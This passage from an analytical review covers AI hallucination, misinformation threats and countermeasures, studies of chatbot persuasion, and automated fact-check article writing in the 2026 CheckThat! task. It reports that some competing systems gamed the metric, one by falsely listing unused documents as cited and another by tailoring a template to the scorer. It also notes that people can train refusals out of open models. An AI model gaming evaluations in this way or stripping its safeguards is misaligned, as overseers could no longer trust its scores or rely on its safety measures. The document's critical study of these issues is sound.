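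In the preprint, the group thought confident errors were hard to fix because models have no inherent measure of factuality and no way to express doubt. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity does carry information about whether its answer is correct. If so, developers could get more honest answers by changing what they reward. The bound doesn't show how often current models hallucinate, though, and better models do avoid some errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted them reliably.

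### Deliberate misuse

The preprint describes four threats from people who want to deceive. In a personalized attack, someone gives a model a target's emails or posts and has it write a scam message that mentions real details of the target's life. Someone could also train a model on a journalist's or fact-checker's articles and publish falsehoods in that person's style. Fake profiles can make a claim look popular, and people are more likely to share a claim that seems popular and less likely to check it. The group cites a network of ChatGPT-run accounts on Twitter/X that replied to and reposted one another.

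The remaining threat exploits the way fact-checkers choose what to check. Suppose they look only at posts with more than 10,000 views, so they would notice a single post with a million views. If someone uses a model to write the same claim in 1,000 different ways, and each version gets 1,000 views, the claim still gets a million views but no post comes near the threshold.

This works only if fact-checkers count views per post. If a program could match even 5% of the versions to the same claim, they would total 50,000 views, well over the threshold. Matching and normalizing claims would therefore be a fairly strong defence, even if the program missed most of the versions. The million views are also an assumption. A model can write 1,000 versions almost for free, but somebody still has to get each one in front of 1,000 people, perhaps with many fake profiles.

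The group worried that such variants would undermine efforts like Meta's third-party fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rate posts. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes from users instead.

### Countermeasures and their limits

The group holds that no single measure will be enough, and the preprint gives limits for nearly all of those it discusses.

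Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and add filters and hidden instructions when they deploy it. But in 2023 several models were free to download, and some could run on a laptop. A person with a copy can remove the instructions and filters, train away the refusals and leave out any watermark, and no company can see the misuse or stop it by closing an account. The group therefore expected openly released models to weaken safety training, watermarks and regulation. They also saw benefits in openness. Only a few rich companies could train the largest models, which made those models hard for outsiders to study, while universities could work with the smaller open ones.

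#### Correcting the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages related to the user's question, adds them to the prompt and has the model write an answer using them. If a user asks whether Crocin prevents COVID-19, the system could find a health agency's page on paracetamol, so the answer would depend less on what the model learned in training. According to the preprint, RAG requires efficient search over large collections and reliable testing, and a model can add plausible errors even with a collection of verified articles.

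The model may also use the documents badly. Atanasova cites findings that models, especially larger ones, often ignore passages that contradict what they have memorised. But convincing misinformation in a passage can sway them. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards guessing.

Knowledge editing changes a fact inside a trained model without retraining it. This is difficult because of what the group calls ripple effects. For example, if a developer changes a model's record of who leads a country, its answers about the leader's party and predecessor should change too. Existing tests mostly checked whether the model gave the new answer to a reworded question and kept unrelated facts unchanged.

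Better evaluation could identify errors before users see them. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods in the preprint, prompts a model with the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of hallucination. It would catch the three different birthdays but would be much less likely to catch a popular myth that the model repeats every time.

#### Identifying and labelling AI text

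Detectors of AI-generated text had failed to distinguish the ChatGPT-run accounts on Twitter/X from genuine ones, and the group expected detection to get harder. They suggested that checking whether a claim is true may matter more than checking whether a machine wrote it. Malicious users can easily bypass watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a program can detect.

Signed provenance instead marks text whose origin is known. The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, and any later change to the text or its record invalidates the signature. The group suggested using this to prove that a person wrote something, but it can't quite do that, because people can also sign text they copied from a chatbot. A signature can show that an article comes from the newspaper named on it, which would help against imitations of a journalist's style.

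The group pointed out that technology changes faster than law, and that malicious users of open models will ignore the rules. Governments have since gone further with labelling. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a duty to mark AI-generated content, and China has required both visible labels and hidden markers since September 2025.

Such labels may do little by themselves. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. The estimated effect of a label was small. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them worked better, reducing the chatbot's effect by at least 2 points on every issue. A law can require political campaigns to disclose this intent, but covert operations won't disclose it.

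The group anticipated that public education could make citizens sceptical of reliable sources too. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people that support this worry. A warning about AI lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article, whereas correcting the article's content did. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for political conversations, so the value of a lesson may depend on what it teaches and what people face afterwards.

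The preprint closes with an agenda for governments, companies and the public. It calls for:

- international coordination of research and laws, partly to avoid an arms race between AI and detection tools;
- rules for high-risk uses, guidelines for journalists and labels on AI-generated public advertisements;
- AI education for people of all ages, with ethics in graduate courses;
- chatbots that explain their limits and provide evidence, along with programs that detect coordinated posting.

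The last of these would address the 1,000 versions of one claim most directly, because it looks for similarities between posts and doesn't depend on knowing who or what wrote them.

### Persuasion since the perspective

There was little evidence on how well chatbots persuade people when the group wrote the preprint, but there is now a good deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

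The group was right that language models could be persuasive, but the reason may be different from the confidence, fluency and personalization that the preprint emphasises. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for this didn't reduce its advantage. The volume of its writing did seem to matter. AI wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters they had coached.

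Surprisingly, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports similar results from an earlier British study, in which chatbots were most persuasive when they packed in facts but tended to become less accurate as they did so. Personalization added little in that study, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. This doesn't settle whether personalization helps scams, where a single convincing detail about the victim may be enough.

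Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate falsehood most directly, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their study, 3,996 Americans each talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Safety measures can therefore work better than the preprint's pessimism might suggest, as long as the person running the model wants to keep them.

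#### The case that the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, disputed fears about the quantity, quality and personalization of AI misinformation. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, they argued, among other things, that more polished text may look less authentic, that better models don't improve the systems that deliver targeted messages, and that most people ignore such messages.

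By 2026, Simon accepted that AI persuades people in experiments but argued that getting their attention is the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Persuasion itself has become very cheap, but the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

A field experiment supports this view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Because people can decline such conversations, the researchers conclude that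 survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that large effects fade. When they contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Evidence from actual campaigns is thin. Atanasova cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which counted 1,065 unreliable AI-generated sites in 16 languages, but that count doesn't show how many people read or believed them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports of covert operations using AI to hold text conversations with the public, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes US campaigns openly trying something similar. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments. This lack of evidence should lower one's estimate of the danger,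 though researchers are least likely to find the covert operations that succeed.

Altay and Mercier have also argued more generally that misinformation is a symptom of deeper social problems. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that it can worsen those problems, which then make people more likely to believe misinformation, and that one should count such indirect effects as well as direct ones. If they are right, a small measured change in opinion could understate the harm. But their reply concerns misinformation in general, and they don't estimate how much AI adds.

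The sceptics' argument about attention is strong against the preprint's four threats, three of which involve showing people content they didn't ask for, but much weaker against ordinary errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is already attentive and wants to believe the answer, and no propagandist has to pay to reach them.

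## Language models as writers of fact-checks, 2025–2026

In the 2024 perspective, Augenstein and colleagues also wrote that language models could help fact-checkers by transcribing speech, summarising documents and matching repeated claims. A person would still reach the verdict and write the article. They were more wary of giving readers fact-checks straight from a model, because an experiment with ChatGPT had gone badly.

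### How readers responded to ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed the same 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines. Others also saw a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5, could reveal one with a button, or saw a fact-check by a person.

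ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 30 points. When participants had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, their average discernment fell by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. When participants could choose whether to see them, the fact-checks had almost no effect. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points and the equivalent measure for sharing by 9 points. ChatGPT's had no measurable effect on that sharing measure.

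ChatGPT did the most harm when it was wrong or unsure. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, and willingness to share them rose by 10. But people also became 11 points more willing to share the three true headlines it got right.

Participants who chose to open a fact-check were also much more likely to believe false headlines, even when ChatGPT correctly called the headlines false. They may have opened fact-checks for headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks misled them.

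ChatGPT's verdicts, rather than readers' distrust of machines, may explain most of the result. The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 16 points but barely lowered belief in false ones. ChatGPT was accurate on the false headlines, where even a correct fact-check made little difference, but it rarely confirmed the true ones, where there was most to gain. The human fact-checks also gave the right verdict every time and commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers tested them a year after the others.

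DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have struggled with the true headlines because they were more recent. A current model that can search the web would probably confirm many more of them, so these 2023 results are a poor guide to how readers would respond to such a model.

### Writing the whole article

ChatGPT's fact-checks were short answers to a question, whereas professional fact-checkers publish full articles. Automated pipelines had left out the step of writing these articles. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026) built a system called Qraft to do it. Chakraborty is ninth of the paper's ten authors, who include staff of Full Fact, Newtral and Pagella Politica.

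The group first interviewed four professional fact-checkers for about an hour each. The fact-checkers wanted an article to explain what the claim means, where it came from and how the evidence leads to the verdict, and to cite public sources so that readers can check every argument. One added that it should say why the claim is worth checking. They expected language models to invent arguments and web addresses and to miss what a speaker implied. One also expected a model to summarise the evidence instead of arguing from it.

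For the claim about Crocin, a summary might include the facts that paracetamol lowers fever and that a virus causes COVID-19. An argument would also include the reasoning that lowering a fever doesn't stop a virus from infecting anyone, so the drug can't keep a person safe.

Qraft receives the claim, the verdict and the evidence, and divides the writing among three language models with different instructions:

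1. The planner, GPT-4o-mini, condenses each document into bullet points and outlines an article that follows guidelines based on the interviews.
2. The writer, also GPT-4o-mini, turns the outline into a draft. The planner compares the draft with the guidelines and revises the outline if necessary, for up to five rounds.
3. The editor, the larger GPT-4o, generates ten questions about unclear passages, and the writer answers them. The editor then lists changes for the writer to make. This stage repeats up to five times.

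Generating an article with Qraft costs about six cents. Sahnan and colleagues compared Qraft on 1,227 claims with several other systems, including a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini and Storm, which writes Wikipedia-style articles. They used FactScore to measure the share of an article's statements that expert-written articles support. Qraft scored 0.83, the single prompt 0.74 and Storm 0.72. Only 1.3% of the web addresses Qraft cited were missing from the evidence, compared with 2.3% for the single prompt. Qraft cited over 90% of the available sources, while the single prompt cited about 30%.

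Qraft did worse than the single prompt on entailment, scoring 0.30 against 0.34. Entailment measures how far the generated article and the expert's article support each other.

The fact-checkers then used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate articles on 12 claims about climate change, without knowing which articles a person had written.

| Quality rated | Expert | Qraft | Single prompt | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
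| Publishability | 4.83 | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.00 |
| Use of evidence | 4.79 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.66 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 3.50 |
| Relevance | 5.00 | 4.47 | 4.41 | 3.75 |
| Explains why the claim matters | 3.25 | 3.75 | 2.83 | 3.41 |

The experts' articles scored far higher on publishability and use of evidence. They scored lower than Qraft's on explaining why the claim matters, but the fact-checkers said that some organisations don't require this.

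Despite its long process, Qraft scored only 0.09 points higher than the single prompt on publishability. A one-point increase for one of the 12 articles would make about the same difference. The single prompt did slightly better on use of evidence, but in the larger automatic test, a language model judge had preferred Qraft on this measure, by 4.56 to 4.11. The two tests used different claims, but the conflicting results are still a reason to doubt that an automatic judge can recognise a good argument.

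The fact-checkers' comments explain the low scores. One Qraft article reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels but didn't say how this related to the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. Other articles repeated themselves or presented something as generally true when it was true only in a particular context.

A publishability score of 3 means that an article could save time as a first draft. But the fact-checkers commented that Qraft's drafts saved little time, because they would have to verify every argument, and that the drafts mainly offered ideas for structure. They were more interested in a tool they could steer at each step. The study used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

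### The CheckThat! competition

The CheckThat! series, which had included claim normalization in 2025, added article writing as Task 3 in 2026. Sahnan, Chakraborty and Nakov organised the task. Teams receive a claim, its verdict and the documents a professional fact-checker consulted, and their program writes an English article with citations (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). The organisers planned for about 26,000 training, 3,300 validation and 1,200 test examples, and the final test set had 1,158.

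The original plan was to average three measures, but CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* page lists four. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, one of the competing teams, define them as follows:

- **Entailment** compares short passages of the generated article with passages of the expert's article, in both directions.
- **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that their sources support.
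- **Citation precision** is the share of cited sentences that their sources support and that cite no unnecessary source.
- **Evidence coverage** is the share of the supplied documents that the article cites at all.

Suppose a program writes an article about Crocin from four documents. It cites three of them, so coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. The article has five sentences with citations, and the sources support four of them, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. One of those four sentences cites two documents when either would have been enough, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60. If entailment is 0.25, the final score is (0.25 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.75)/4 = 0.60.

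Under these rules, a false sentence without a citation doesn't affect recall or precision, and a document counts towards coverage even if it is unrelated to the sentence that cites it.

The teams presented their systems in Jena in September 2026. The organisers' baseline was a single prompt to GPT-5-mini.

| System | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Evidence coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
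| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| SourceMinds | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| DS@GT ARC | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |

Truong and Tian's program, described in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), came third, almost entirely because of its coverage. It discards documents that are empty or seem irrelevant, then adds a sentence listing them as sources that it consulted but could not access, so that they still count as cited. Truong and Tian say that they added this sentence to raise the score and that it doesn't reflect real use of the documents.

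The second-placed system, described in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026), went further by filling in a fixed template. After an opening sentence, the program takes one sentence from each document, puts "According to" and the name of the website in front of it, and adds the citation. A small language model, the same one the official scorer uses and with the same prompt, checks whether the scorer is likely to accept each sentence, but it writes none of the text.

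This list of quotations came second with a score of 0.484, behind a winner that scored about 0.546 and had much more accurate citations. The score fell when Galat and Rizoiu had larger language models write the articles instead. A list of quotations is close to the summary of evidence without argument that the fact-checkers had feared, so its second place suggests that the score rewards orderly citation far more than reasoning.

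Entailment comes closest to measuring the argument, because it compares the article with an expert's. But Galat and Rizoiu found that style strongly affects the score. Short articles may also score lower, because they can't cover most of a long one, however good their argument is. Hasan and colleagues attribute their low score to the weakness Sahnan and colleagues had found: sound facts without an argument connecting them to the verdict. However, they asked for articles of 250 to 450 words, while the experts' articles average 2,105, so length may also have lowered the score.

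The organisers also planned to have a language model rank the teams by writing quality. This ranking could penalise a list of quotations, but the disagreement over Qraft suggests that fact-checkers would need to check it.

#### What the supplied verdict leaves untested

Task 3 starts after a professional has found the evidence and decided what it shows, so a high score doesn't show whether a system could check a new claim by itself. A separate CheckThat! task in 2026 tested systems' verdicts on claims involving numbers and dates, but it also supplied evidence.

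The competition also doesn't test what happens when the verdict is wrong. If someone gave a system the Crocin claim marked "true", it should point out that the evidence contradicts the verdict. It might instead write that paracetamol lowers fever, cite a health agency correctly, and conclude without a citation that the drug keeps people safe. That article could still have perfect recall and precision. One fact-checker whom Sahnan and colleagues interviewed had already seen language models invent arguments to fit a verdict.

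Hasan and colleagues told their system to report conflicts between the evidence and the verdict, but the competition's scores don't measure how often it did. A simple test would be to reverse some of the verdicts and count how many of the resulting articles report a conflict.

Truong and Tian compared a plain prompt with one that told the model to write an article leading to the supplied verdict. On 200 development examples, the second prompt raised the mean score from 0.313 to 0.430. Citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210, but entailment, which measures how closely the article matches the expert's, rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. It is odd that knowing the verdict helped mainly with citations, and other differences between the prompts may explain some of the gain.

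### Modelling the reader

An article with the right verdict and a sound argument may still not change readers' beliefs. Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Psychology of Falsehood* that research on misinformation should study how people form beliefs as well as whether claims are true. Chakraborty is the last of the survey's seven authors.

Nandi and colleagues give the example of a headline about a doctor who died after a second vaccine dose. The headline was accurate but left out the cause of death and the doctor's medical history, so people who already distrusted vaccines could take it as confirmation. A program that checked only the stated fact would find nothing wrong. They also argue that people respond to a story as a whole, so a larger story about institutions betraying the public may remain convincing even after a fact-checker refutes separate claims about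 vaccines and bioweapons.

They want detectors to account for emotional framing, repetition and several biases. These include confirmation bias (favouring information that fits one's beliefs), anchoring (relying too much on the first thing one hears), the availability heuristic (judging something likely because examples come easily to mind) and groupthink (members of a close group suppressing their doubts).

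Nandi and colleagues rely mostly on established psychology, along with recent computing studies that they interpret in psychological terms. In one of these studies, programs became much worse at detecting fake news after a language model had rewritten it in another style. This supports their case fairly directly, because readers also use style to decide what to trust. In another, language models gave up correct answers under persuasion, which Nandi and colleagues compare to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. This is much weaker evidence about people, because a model can change its answer without any discomfort and, as Nandi and colleagues accept, human beliefs also depend on emotion and experience.

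Their most ambitious proposal is a simulated society in which some models would play people with different biases, others would send them messages, and a third group would monitor the results and suggest changes. Developers could then estimate a message's effect before real people saw it.

It is hard to know whether the simulated reactions are right. A fact-checker can compare the Crocin claim with medical evidence, but there's no comparable record of how each reader would feel about it. Nandi and colleagues themselves call the reliability of existing simulated data questionable, since a model's reactions may reflect hallucination, its own biases or the wording of the prompt. They also say that no dataset covers several psychological biases at once and that people's subjectivity makes such biases hard to model.

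A detector that accurately predicted readers' reactions would still have to check the facts to identify misinformation, because public health campaigns also use emotion and repetition, and a frightening message can be true.

Researchers can measure reactions directly, but DeVerna and colleagues needed more than 2,000 people to test 40 headlines. Their results also contradicted the predictions they had registered in advance. When ChatGPT's fact-check of a false headline was uncertain, people believed the headline more, although earlier research had suggested that readers treat an uncertain fact-check as a sign of falsehood. A simulated society would need to predict such unexpected results before fact-checkers could rely on it.
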